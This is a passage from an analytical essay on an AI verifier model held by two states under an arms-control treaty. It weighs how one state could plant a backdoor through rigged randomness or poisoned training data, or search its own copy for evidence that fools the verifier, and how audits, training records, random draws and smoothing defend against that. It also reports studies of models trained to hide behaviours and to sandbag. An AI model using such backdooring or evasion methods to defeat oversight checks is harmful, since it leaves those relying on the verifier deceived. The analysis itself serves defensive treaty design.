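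w₁ cos θ₁ + w₂ cos θ₂ + … + wₘ cos θₘ,

where each angle θ depends on the input and on some of the random numbers. A dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a rigged source. They look random, but adding the secret key to any input turns every angle by about half a circle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Anyone who could tell the rigged numbers from honest ones could also solve a mathematical problem that underlies some modern encryption.

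The trainer can therefore run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. This backdoor is easier for others to exploit than the signature version, because anyone who works out the key from one triggered input can use it on every other input.

A language model with 400 billion weights has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting numbers could survive this training and stay hidden from someone who has the weights. Their proof therefore doesn't show that a backdoor in the verifier would be undetectable to B.

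### Poisoning the training data

A state could poison the training data by adding documents that teach the model to respond to a trigger, and might not need to edit the weights or even run the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents such an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

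Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

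At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the effect, even though the poison made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If 250 documents were also enough for a 400-billion-weight verifier trained on eight trillion tokens, about one token in 19 million would be poisoned. That is a long extrapolation, since the verifier would be about thirty times larger than the largest model tested.

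Gibberish is also a much simpler fault than a plausible wrong verdict. In smaller tests, Souly and colleagues used triggers that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. But the experiments didn't establish whether a backdoor from the main training run survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, or whether planting more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

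Poisoning is a particular worry if the states build the verifier from a public model, because anyone could have put 250 poisoned pages on the web before the model's developer collected the training data. A third country might have planted the trigger, and neither A nor B would know about it.

B might find a backdoor planted through training data easier to reconstruct than one that A wrote directly into the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor can't have the secrecy of a digital signature if the rule for its trigger enters training only through the labels on the examples. If A's training procedure can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, B can learn it too by running the same procedure on 1,000 examples of its own. A rule too hard for B to learn this way is also too hard for A to install. In tests on four language models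 with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

B's difficulty is getting the examples. As Kaneko points out, having the weights doesn't give B any, and a state that uses its trigger once in two years gives its rival almost nothing to learn from. The proof also doesn't cover rigged random numbers, direct edits to the weights, or training texts that A has optimised to carry the rule.

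### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B may be able to disable a backdoor that it can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which is to run the model several times with random noise added to the input and average the answers. Noise of a degree or two would destroy a signature in the last digits of temperature readings. But if A knows how much noise to expect, it can design a trigger that survives it. B could add more noise, but that would also obscure the real evidence.

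*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) is inspired by a property called random self-reducibility. Some questions can be answered by combining the answers to several random-looking ones. Suppose the model computes T(x), a weighted total of a list of readings x. B could pick a random list r, ask the model for T(x + r) and T(r), and subtract the second from the first to get T(x). The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches it.

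This kind of defence works even against undetectable backdoors and needs only query access, but it depends on the true answers having a suitable structure. Totals have that structure, but answers to "Are these logs consistent with the treaty?" probably don't. The states could still separate some of the arithmetic from that question and protect the arithmetic this way.

Further training may also help. In Souly and colleagues' tests, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 review, describes another training method that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. But Goldwasser and Kim's paper shows how to rebuild any network so that its answers stay the same but standard training has no effect on it. B would at least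 notice if a training run left every weight unchanged. The states would have to do any further training before they sign the manifest, because it changes the hash.

### Inspecting the weights before signing

Identical copies let B spend months examining the model's internals before accepting it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that examiners who have the weights find more problems, partly because many query-only attacks are less efficient versions of white-box ones. Later experiments only partly support this.

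Query-only testing can fail. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion weights that secretly favoured one party in narrow circumstances. Five query-only techniques detected none of these loyalties when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, even if they knew the circumstances. B might do better, since it would suspect from the start that a backdoor in A's model favours A.

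The broadest comparison is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, trained the models not to confess, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent had ten guesses per investigation, and any correct guess counted as a success.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, none of which reads the model's internal values, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. Some white-box tools sent it after false leads, and it often failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger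 auditor might make better use of the same tools.

Despite these results, B may still gain a good deal from having the weights. The best tools worked by writing the start of the model's answer for it, making it write the user's side of the conversation, or giving it raw text to continue. B can do all this with its own copy, but couldn't if it were limited to submitting evidence under a fixed prompt and reading one of three verdicts.

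One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. B could similarly have its copy write sample logs, then look for odd recurring phrases.

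The results for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, are less clear. Sheshadri and colleagues say that query-only access wasn't enough to identify sandbagging models in an earlier auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes that game, which had ten models and one team of auditors. Several white-box methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging.

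Tools built to find backdoors have done better. One scan in the 2026 review looks for memorised poisoned examples and tries to reconstruct the trigger from them. It found 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms among 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the scan works mainly on fixed triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how further training changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. This method flagged every backdoor in tests on small models. It also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, until the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes. To use it, B would need some honestly trained verifiers for comparison, which it could make by repeating the extra training on the same public model that A started from.

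A search that finds a working trigger may not find the one that A planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the search mostly found garbled strings that were unrelated to the original triggers but worked almost as well as they did. With only a string like that, B would know that the model had a fault, but it couldn't search A's old logs for the real trigger because it wouldn't know what the trigger was.

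A also has the weights, so it can test the model with every published detector and then hand over a version that none of them flags.

If B finds what looks like a planted fault, A may dispute it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear inspections, where inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They judge that methods for interpreting a model's internals can't yet provide conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. A working trigger is easier to demonstrate, because anyone with a copy of the model can add the trigger to logs that show a violation and see the verdict change. But A could reply that the trigger exploits an ordinary weakness that nobody planted. The treaty should therefore let either state reject a proposed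 model without proving sabotage.

### Keeping a record of the training

Since inspection can't rule out a backdoor, the states could also control how they train the model. They could begin by agreeing on the training data and publishing its hash. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that links commitments to the training data, the model and its answers, so that a later audit has to use the originals. If B became suspicious two years after signing, A couldn't hand over a cleaned-up data set. But the commitment doesn't show whether the original data was clean. If it contained 250 poisoned pages, the states would hash those too.

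The states should also draw the random seed together. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the data, and an attacker who controls only these numbers can plant Goldwasser and Kim's white-box backdoor. A and B could draw the seed with the same commit-and-reveal method they would use to choose between two machines. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also gives a way for a trainer to prove that it committed to a seed in advance. The states should fix the data before drawing the seed, or A could choose documents to suit it. A jointly drawn seed doesn't prevent poisoned data or stop A from editing the weights after training.

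B can catch such edits by re-running parts of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals. The checker starts from one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the version the trainer saved. Researchers later found ways to fool the original rule for choosing which stretches to check, so B should pick them at random after A has committed to the whole record.

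Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computing that such re-runs require "a tall order", but they are writing about work that one state wants to hide from the other. A and B will both own the verifier, so B can repeat the training on its own chips. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training the verifier on eight trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 56 days on ten thousand chips like those in the opening example, and repeating 1% of it would take about 13 hours. (The treaty might have to exempt this run from its own cap.)

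*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents an easier way to keep a record of training. For every update to the weights, the system records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with a hash of the data used. It links these records in a chain and replays a random 1% of the updates. On models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected nearly every undeclared addition, removal or swap of data large enough to poison a model, and it slowed training by at most 19%. The statistical test from Choi and colleagues, which relies on a model's brief memory of text it has just been trained on, is much worse at detecting additions.

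If A spread 250 undeclared documents over 250 updates, replaying 1% of the updates would miss them all with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If A packed them into ten updates, the chance would rise to about 90%. But in Souly and colleagues' language-switching tests, models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because a model has to be trained on the poison in a certain number of separate updates. Replaying 1% of the updates would probably miss a direct edit to the weights, disguised as a single update, 99 times out of 100. B should therefore also replay the updates that changed the weights most.

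Part of Liu and Sharma's system runs on the trainer's own computers, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its output. This is a large assumption when the trainer is a state, so B might want its own staff and equipment at the site. The checker also needs the starting weights. If the verifier began as a public model, B can replay the extra training for treaty work but not the original training, unless the developer kept a full record and will share it. The states may have to choose between a model that reveals few secrets and one whose full training history they can check.

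Even if B replayed every update, it wouldn't catch poison in documents that both states had approved. Each state could have the right to reject, without giving a reason, any document the other proposes. Nobody can read eight trillion tokens, but the extra training for treaty work might need only a few thousand examples, which both states could read in full.

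## Searching one's own copy for inputs that fool it

Even a verifier model that nobody has sabotaged will misjudge some evidence. With its own copy, state A can look for those mistakes in private before it submits anything.

Suppose A has broken the cap and must submit a month of records. It can run a draft through its copy and, if the answer is "inconsistent", change the draft and try again. Because A has the weights, it can read the score behind each answer, so it knows whether a change brought the model closer to "consistent" even when the verdict stayed the same. A publishes the hash of its evidence only once it gets the verdict it wants. B then receives one submission and one verdict, and can't tell how many drafts A tried.

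The search takes little compute. Ten chips like those in the opening example can process a case with 100,000 tokens of evidence in about 20 seconds, or more than 4,000 such cases a day. If a treaty body held the only copy and answered 50 questions a year, the same number of trials would take over 80 years, and B would know about each one.

This is the main cost of identical copies, and its size depends largely on how much harder the search would be without the weights.

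### How small changes add up

A model far simpler than any real verifier is enough to show why the weights help. Suppose it turns the evidence into 10,000 numbers, called features, and computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀,

where each x is a feature and each weight w is either 0.01 or −0.01. A score above zero means "inconsistent" and a score below zero means "consistent". A can change each feature by at most 0.01, which is too little for anyone to notice.

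If A raises or lowers 10,000 features at random, each change moves the score up or down by 0.0001. The changes mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If A knows the weights, it can lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one. Every change then lowers the score, which falls by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. Evidence that scored 0.4 now scores −0.6, and the verdict changes to "consistent".

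Random guessing is much less effective than knowing the weights. Random changes lower the score by 0.05 only about once in 3.5 million attempts, and lowering it by 1.0 would require guessing correctly for all 10,000 features.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If a model has n features and their weights have an average size of m, changing every feature by ε can move the score by εmn, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Changes chosen to move the score have √n times the effect of random ones, which is 100 times with 10,000 features and 1,000 times with a million. Satellite images can have many millions of pixels. In one demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label an image classifier gave a photograph by altering the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can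 record.

For the same reason, a model that copes well with random errors may still be easy to fool on purpose. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered images of handwritten digits, and the networks still misread at least 86% of adversarial images.

A real verifier is more complex than a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks behave enough like one, because their designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. However, a survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), finds no consensus on why networks can be fooled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the problem to networks packing more features into their internal values than there is room to keep apart. In its experiments on toy models, tighter packing made the models easier to fool,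 and training them to resist attacks loosened the packing.

According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), adversarial inputs exist for a linear model if the case is further from the true dividing line between the two answers than from the model's. For example, a training run at twice the treaty's cap is clearly a violation, but the model's score for it might be only just above zero.

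### What secret weights would have saved

Under joint custody, A would have to learn the weights by asking questions. If every answer included the exact score, about 10,000 questions would be enough. Each answer would give A an equation with known features and score but unknown weights, and 10,000 suitable equations determine 10,000 weights. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes this attack on commercial services that report a model's confidence, and applies it to neural networks as well as simpler models.

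A treaty body could limit A to 50 questions a year, so that asking 10,000 would take 200 years. If it also released only verdicts, each carrying about 1.6 bits, A would learn at most 79 bits a year. Learning just which weights are positive takes 10,000 bits, which would require at least 126 years of perfectly chosen questions, and longer in practice. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) discusses extraction attacks that do not solve equations in this way and need up to 100 times as many queries.

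But A doesn't need to know the sign of every weight. If it guesses 60% of the signs correctly, 6,000 of its changes lower the score and 4,000 raise it, so the score still falls by 0.2, which is 20 times the typical effect of random changes. A could get guesses that accurate from a different model that resembles the verifier, without asking the treaty body anything.

### Attacks that transfer from look-alike models

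An adversarial input made for one model often fools another, even if the two have different designs and training data. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this with two digit-reading networks, an ordinary one and a larger one hardened by training that included adversarial inputs.

The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images made using its own weights and 40.9% of those made using the hardened network's. The hardened network misclassified 17.9% of images made using its own weights and 19.6% of those made using the ordinary network's. A look-alike was therefore about half as useful as the real weights for attacking the ordinary network, and just as useful for attacking the hardened one. Both networks were tiny by today's standards, so these percentages can't predict how often a verifier with 400 billion weights would be fooled.

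Researchers have since invented many ways to make attacks transfer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 30 of them, along with 29 attacks that rely on queries. Transfer is still unreliable. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reports that it tends to work badly when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, although attacking several look-alikes at once helps. A wants a particular answer, "consistent", but there are only three possible answers, whereas a common test for image classifiers has 1,000.

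The more closely the look-alike resembles the verifier, the less A loses by not having the verifier's weights. If the states build the verifier from a public model to limit the damage from theft, A can download that model, which is similar to the verifier, no matter who holds the finished version. If both states check the training by agreeing on the data and the random seed, A may be able to repeat the training and get almost the same model. Joint custody keeps the weights secret only if A doesn't know how to make them, but B has good reasons to want both states to know how they were made.

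### The same models, with and without the weights

Moon and colleagues attacked the same image classifiers in two ways. The white-box attack used the classifier's weights to calculate the best direction for each change, while the query-only attack used only the classifier's scores. The limit in the table is the most an attack could change any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target | Limit | Success with the weights | Success with queries only | Average queries |
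|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, any wrong answer | 0.05 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 722 |
| Photographs, any wrong answer | 0.03 | 99.9% | 95.9% | 1,129 |
| Photographs, any wrong answer | 0.01 | 99.5% | 81.3% | 2,141 |
| Photographs, one chosen wrong answer | 0.05 | 100% | 99.9% | 7,485 |
| Small images, hardened model | 0.03 | 47.2% | 48.0% | 1,261 |

Having the weights mainly saves time. The white-box attack took 20 steps in most of these tests and 200 when it had to produce one particular answer. Having the weights raised the success rate most when the changes had to be very small, as they would under a treaty if B's analysts also examined the evidence. It made no real difference against the hardened model, although a white-box attack with more than 20 steps might have done better.

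Query-only attacks now need far fewer queries than they did then. *Square Attack* (2019), which searches at random, beat a white-box attack on several models. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of published results, lists two attacks that succeeded at least 99% of the time, averaging 73 and 27 queries. If a treaty body limited A to 50 queries a year, A could make 27 in a little over six months, so the limit would not be much protection on its own.

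The treaty body protects the verifier much better if it also withholds the scores, because both of those fast attacks depend on them. According to Moon and colleagues, attacks that see only the model's decision typically need up to a million queries per image. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) calls even 10,000 queries "a huge number in reality" and allows its own attack only 2,000. With 50 verdicts a year and no scores, A could hardly search the verifier directly and would have to rely on look-alikes.

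Joint custody would also leave a record of what each state submitted. If A submitted the same power logs thirty times with tiny differences, B would probably realize that A was looking for inputs that fool the AI.

### How well hardened image classifiers hold up

A's private search would matter less if the verifier were hard to fool. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make image classifiers harder to fool. They measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker alters each one within a fixed limit.

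*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public ranking that attacks every model with the same four methods. The table compares the most robust model on each of three standard tests with the best ordinary model.

| Test | Limit on each colour value | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
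|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 categories) | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On ImageNet, the attacks overturned about a fifth of the most robust model's correct answers. An ordinary model would do much worse, but this is still not good enough for a treaty. If A had ten photographs to choose from, each with an independent one-in-five chance of fooling the model, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that did.

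Hardening also makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The most robust ImageNet model is 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but hardened ImageNet models are still 8.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary models with the same architecture. A hardened verifier could give more wrong verdicts on honest evidence, and the states would have to deal with those errors every month, whether or not anyone ever tried to fool it.

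A robust-accuracy score also covers only one kind of change to the input. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 ranking, argues that measuring the size of a change in several ways reveals failures that a single measure misses. However, the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. The adversary won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that used 4,096 steps of search per move. The researchers later beat KataGo when it used up to ten million steps per move. A robust system ought to be easier to build in Go, because the best programs play far better than any human and an opponent can only make legal moves.

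The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo's network wrongly rates as safe until the adversary captures it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to do this without a computer. *Human games*, a page from the project, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose.

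Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences.

The first defence was KataGo's own. Its developer had added examples of the ring attack to the program's training, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same trick. They also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An adversary that exploited it won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search. KataGo's developer then added examples of the new attacks too, but another version of the ring attack still won 56% of games against the network from May 2024, even when that network used 65,536 steps of search.

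The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained an adversary and then trained KataGo to beat it. The final program beat nearly every adversary it had met in training. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program, won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of search. At 4,096 steps, this adversary won only 4%, but the last adversary from the arms race still won 42% at 65,536 steps.

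For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. It also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. The original adversary is too weak to beat a professional-level program by playing well, so the trick must have transferred for it to win even these few games.

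These attackers could run the program's network on any position, but none of them had its weights. The states might consider a similar arrangement for the treaty, locking the weights inside each machine while letting each state use its copy freely. Judging by Go, free use would be enough for A to find serious weaknesses.

In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the results, KataGo's developer explained why the ring attack is so hard to eliminate. Rings vary in size, in the stones inside them and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. They seldom occur when the program trains by playing against itself, so it has little chance to learn about them. Each adversary probably finds one or two of the many flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and gains nothing by finding the rest. The two-stone gift depends on a rule against repeating positions, which hardly ever affects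 the best move. Even in positions where it does, changing the rule doesn't change the network's predictions.

The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a program that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining the program cut successful attacks on its main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339. An attacker trained from scratch then found a different weak point.

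The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. Nobody appears to have published an attack on them yet, so it is unclear whether they are harder to beat.

The defences did increase the amount of computation an attack needed. The adversary that won 81% of its games took about 1,400 days of work on a single graphics chip. Ten thousand such chips could do that in under four hours if the work divided perfectly. Each trial against a 400-billion-weight verifier would take far more computation than a Go move, but A can also use far more computing power than a research group can.

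### What carries over to a treaty verifier

Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks than in Go. The verifier's task is more open-ended, since an engineer can describe the same repair in thousands of ways. The verifier is also unlikely to be as far ahead of human inspectors as KataGo is ahead of human players.

According to its developer, KataGo is weak in situations that were rare in its training. For the verifier, such situations would include real violations. If no state has yet broken such an agreement, the verifier must learn what cheating looks like from invented examples, and A could look for a way to cheat that nobody thought to include.

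However, a Go adversary has advantages that A lacks. It chooses every other move, can respond to the program's moves, and can lose a thousand games without consequences. A makes a single submission, controls only part of what is in it, and faces an accusation if the attempt fails.

The percentages for image classifiers can't be read as estimates for the verifier. The attacks in RobustBench can alter every pixel of an image, but A can't edit the photographs that B's satellites take. The benchmark's measure of how much an input has changed also has no obvious equivalent for documents. A change of 4/255 is small in any photograph, but changing one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it.

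The states would need their own standard, and research on Go offers a possible one. Tseng and colleagues call a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. By analogy, the verifier should never accept evidence that a competent inspector would reject. This standard is demanding, and the Go program KataGo still doesn't meet the Go version.

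It seems safest to assume that A, with its own copy and a year to search, will find some inputs that fool the verifier. A would still have to turn those inputs into evidence, which is a separate problem.

### What limits the attacker

In the laboratory, an attacker edits the file that the model reads. Under the treaty, some of that file will come from instruments and records outside A's control. In the linear example, if A can change only 500 of the 10,000 features, it can move the score by at most 0.05 instead of 1.0.

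To influence a satellite image, A has to change something on the ground, and the change has to work from different angles, in different light, and at whatever resolution the satellite has. A can test simulated images on its copy, but it can't know exactly what the real ones will look like. This uncertainty would hardly matter if the score were linear, because a given change would then have the same effect on every input. In a deep network, the best change usually depends on the rest of the image.

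Suppose new cooling equipment is visible in twelve of forty images, and A's disguise works in 80% of images. If the images are independent, the chance that it works in all twelve is about 7%. Real images would resemble one another, which improves A's chances, but A can't stop B from taking more of them.

Requiring logs to add up restricts A less than one might expect. Suppose the 10,000 features are power readings from one month, about 14 an hour, and half of the weights are positive. The changes that lower the score most will raise half the readings and lower the other half, so the monthly total stays the same. Even if every hourly total had to stay the same, A could still move the score by about 0.8 if the positive and negative weights were randomly mixed. Checking the sums removes only a few of A's choices, while a second measurement of the same quantity, from a sealed meter that A can't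 adjust, removes almost all of them.

People who see the same evidence as the model may catch a violation it misses, because an adversarial input changes only the model's answer and leaves the signs of the violation in the evidence. For example, a run that draws ten megawatts for thirty days uses 7,200 megawatt-hours, which still appear in the power record. If the evidence is shared, B's analysts can see in that record that supposedly idle chips drew ten megawatts, and ask why the verdict was "consistent". B has no such check when the evidence is secret.

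If A has complete control over the secret logs, though, it doesn't need adversarial inputs. It can submit invented logs instead, and hardening the model would not help. A can still use its copy to find and correct contradictions in the invented logs.

Adversarial inputs therefore matter most when A can influence the evidence but can't replace it. The network taps and signed meter readings would stop A from inventing its logs. That would push A towards using adversarial inputs, but it would also limit how much of the evidence A could influence.

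B can also use its own copy to choose among genuine files. If B has a thousand genuine photographs of A's data centre and may submit forty, it can privately try different sets of forty until the model outputs "inconsistent". Every signature would be valid, because B hasn't altered any of the photographs. A could do the same wherever it can choose which of its records to submit. Signatures don't protect against this unless the treaty specifies in advance which files count.

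A can test inputs on its own copy in private, but its final submission stays on record. Both states have signed the list of shared evidence and can keep the files, so B can rerun an old case whenever it learns something new about the model. An input that fools the verifier in March could expose A's deception in June if B's engineers have found the same weakness in their own copy by then.

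## Reducing the value of a discovered weakness

A weakness in the verifier is most valuable to a state that can test its evidence on the exact model that will evaluate it. The simplest defence is to leave part of that model undecided until the state has committed to its evidence.

### Fixing the settings after the evidence

Under this rule, A first publishes the hash of its evidence. The two states then draw a random number to settle whatever they have left open, which could be the order in which the verifier reads the files, the wording of its instructions, or which of several agreed versions of the model gives the verdict.

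Suppose the states have signed manifests for 16 versions, trained from different random seeds, and A's doctored logs get past 12 of them. If A knew which version it would face, it could adjust the logs and would nearly always succeed. With a late draw, its chance is 75% in any month. A violation that lasts six months has to get past six draws, which has a chance of 0.75⁶, or about 18%.

But A has all 16 versions, so it will look for logs that fool every one. To keep A from testing its logs on the final version, the states could create that version only after A has published its hash. They would give the verifier a short extra round of training on examples that the draw picks from an agreed list. Training on 50 million tokens of examples would take about fifty minutes on a hundred chips like those in the opening example.

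A can still train fifty models privately with the same recipe and test its logs on them. If the logs fool 45 of the models, A knows before submitting anything that it has about a 90% chance of passing in one month and a 53% chance of passing six months in a row. Models that share most of their training probably share many weaknesses, so a late draw works well against a weakness in one version but poorly against one that all versions have.

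Extra training for every case also requires both states to produce bit-identical weights and sign a new manifest, and the new version would give a verdict without having been tested. A fixed list of 16 models avoids these problems, but the states would have to inspect all 16 for backdoors instead of one.

The same draw can protect A. B commits to all thousand photographs before the draw picks the forty, so B cannot submit only the ones that look worst.

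### When one state refuses to reveal

The states can draw the random number by commit and reveal, as they would to choose between two machines. After A publishes the hash of its evidence, each state picks a secret number, a for A and b for B, and publishes its hash. B then reveals b, and A reveals a. They add the two numbers and divide by 16, and the remainder, from 0 to 15, is the number of the version they use. For example, if dividing a by 16 leaves 11 and dividing b by 16 leaves 9, those remainders add up to 20. Dividing 20 by 16 leaves 4, so version 4 judges the case.

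Once B has revealed b, A knows the result of the draw and B doesn't. If the draw picked one of the four versions that A's logs don't fool, A may report a computer fault and never reveal its number. If the states then simply drew again, A's chance of success would rise from 75% to about 94%, and a third draw would raise it above 98%.

So A has to lose the case if it refuses. The treaty could record "inconsistent" if A doesn't reveal its number within a day. B has less to gain by refusing, because it has to reveal b before it knows a. If B stays silent, the states could use A's number alone. B won't want that, because A may have picked its number to suit its logs.

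A real fault, such as a power cut, could make A lose a case even though it had acted honestly. Cryptographers have designed commitments that the other side can open without help after a long calculation, lasting perhaps a day. If A used one, B could recover the number on its own, so A would not gain by refusing to reveal it or lose because of a power cut.

### Certifying a verdict with random noise

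A late draw can also supply random noise for randomised smoothing. The states run the verifier many times on the same evidence, adding fresh noise to every number each time, and take the majority verdict. Of the defences here, only this one offers a mathematical guarantee that holds even if A has the weights.

For two possible answers, here "inconsistent" and anything else, the guarantee is that the majority verdict can't change unless A moves the evidence by at least

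R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius, a straight-line distance that you get by squaring the change to each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. The noise follows a bell curve, and σ is its standard deviation, or typical size. p is the probability that a noisy run gives the majority verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

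The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the evidence, with 99% of the cloud on the "inconsistent" side of the model's dividing line. A has to shift the cloud until half of it lies on the other side. The easiest dividing line for A is a straight one, which would be 1.16 from the centre if it cut off 1% of the cloud, so A has to move the cloud at least that far whatever the line's shape.

But a certificate doesn't necessarily make the model harder to fool. In the earlier linear example, A changed 10,000 features by 0.01 each, for a total distance of 1.0, which is less than 1.16. However, the original evidence scored only 0.4, and noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves that model's score by 0.5. Only about 79% of noisy runs would give "inconsistent", so the certified radius is 0.4 and A's attack still works.

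The states can use the certificate to decide which verdicts are firm enough to accept. They might require a radius of at least 1.0 and treat anything less as "more evidence needed". In the linear example, A would then have to push the score from 0.4 to −1.0, which takes changes of 0.014 per feature instead of just over 0.004.

Honest evidence has to meet the same standard, and noise makes that harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5 nearly obscures a satellite image. The states would have to train the verifier to read noisy evidence and accept that it would miss fine detail. They would also need 688 runs, all giving the same verdict, to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. If each run uses ten chips for 20 seconds, doing them one after another takes just under four hours. Large files are also a problem because changing each of a million pixels by 0.01 amounts to a distance of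 10, far beyond any radius in this example.

The states can't add a little noise to a sentence in the same way, but they could leave out files at random instead. If A has doctored 5 of 100 files and each run reads five files at random, about 77% of runs will contain no doctored file. A can then influence at most 23% of the votes, so a verdict that would have won more than 73% of them on the true files keeps its majority. But a model that reads only five files at a time may never read the power record together with the log that contradicts it.

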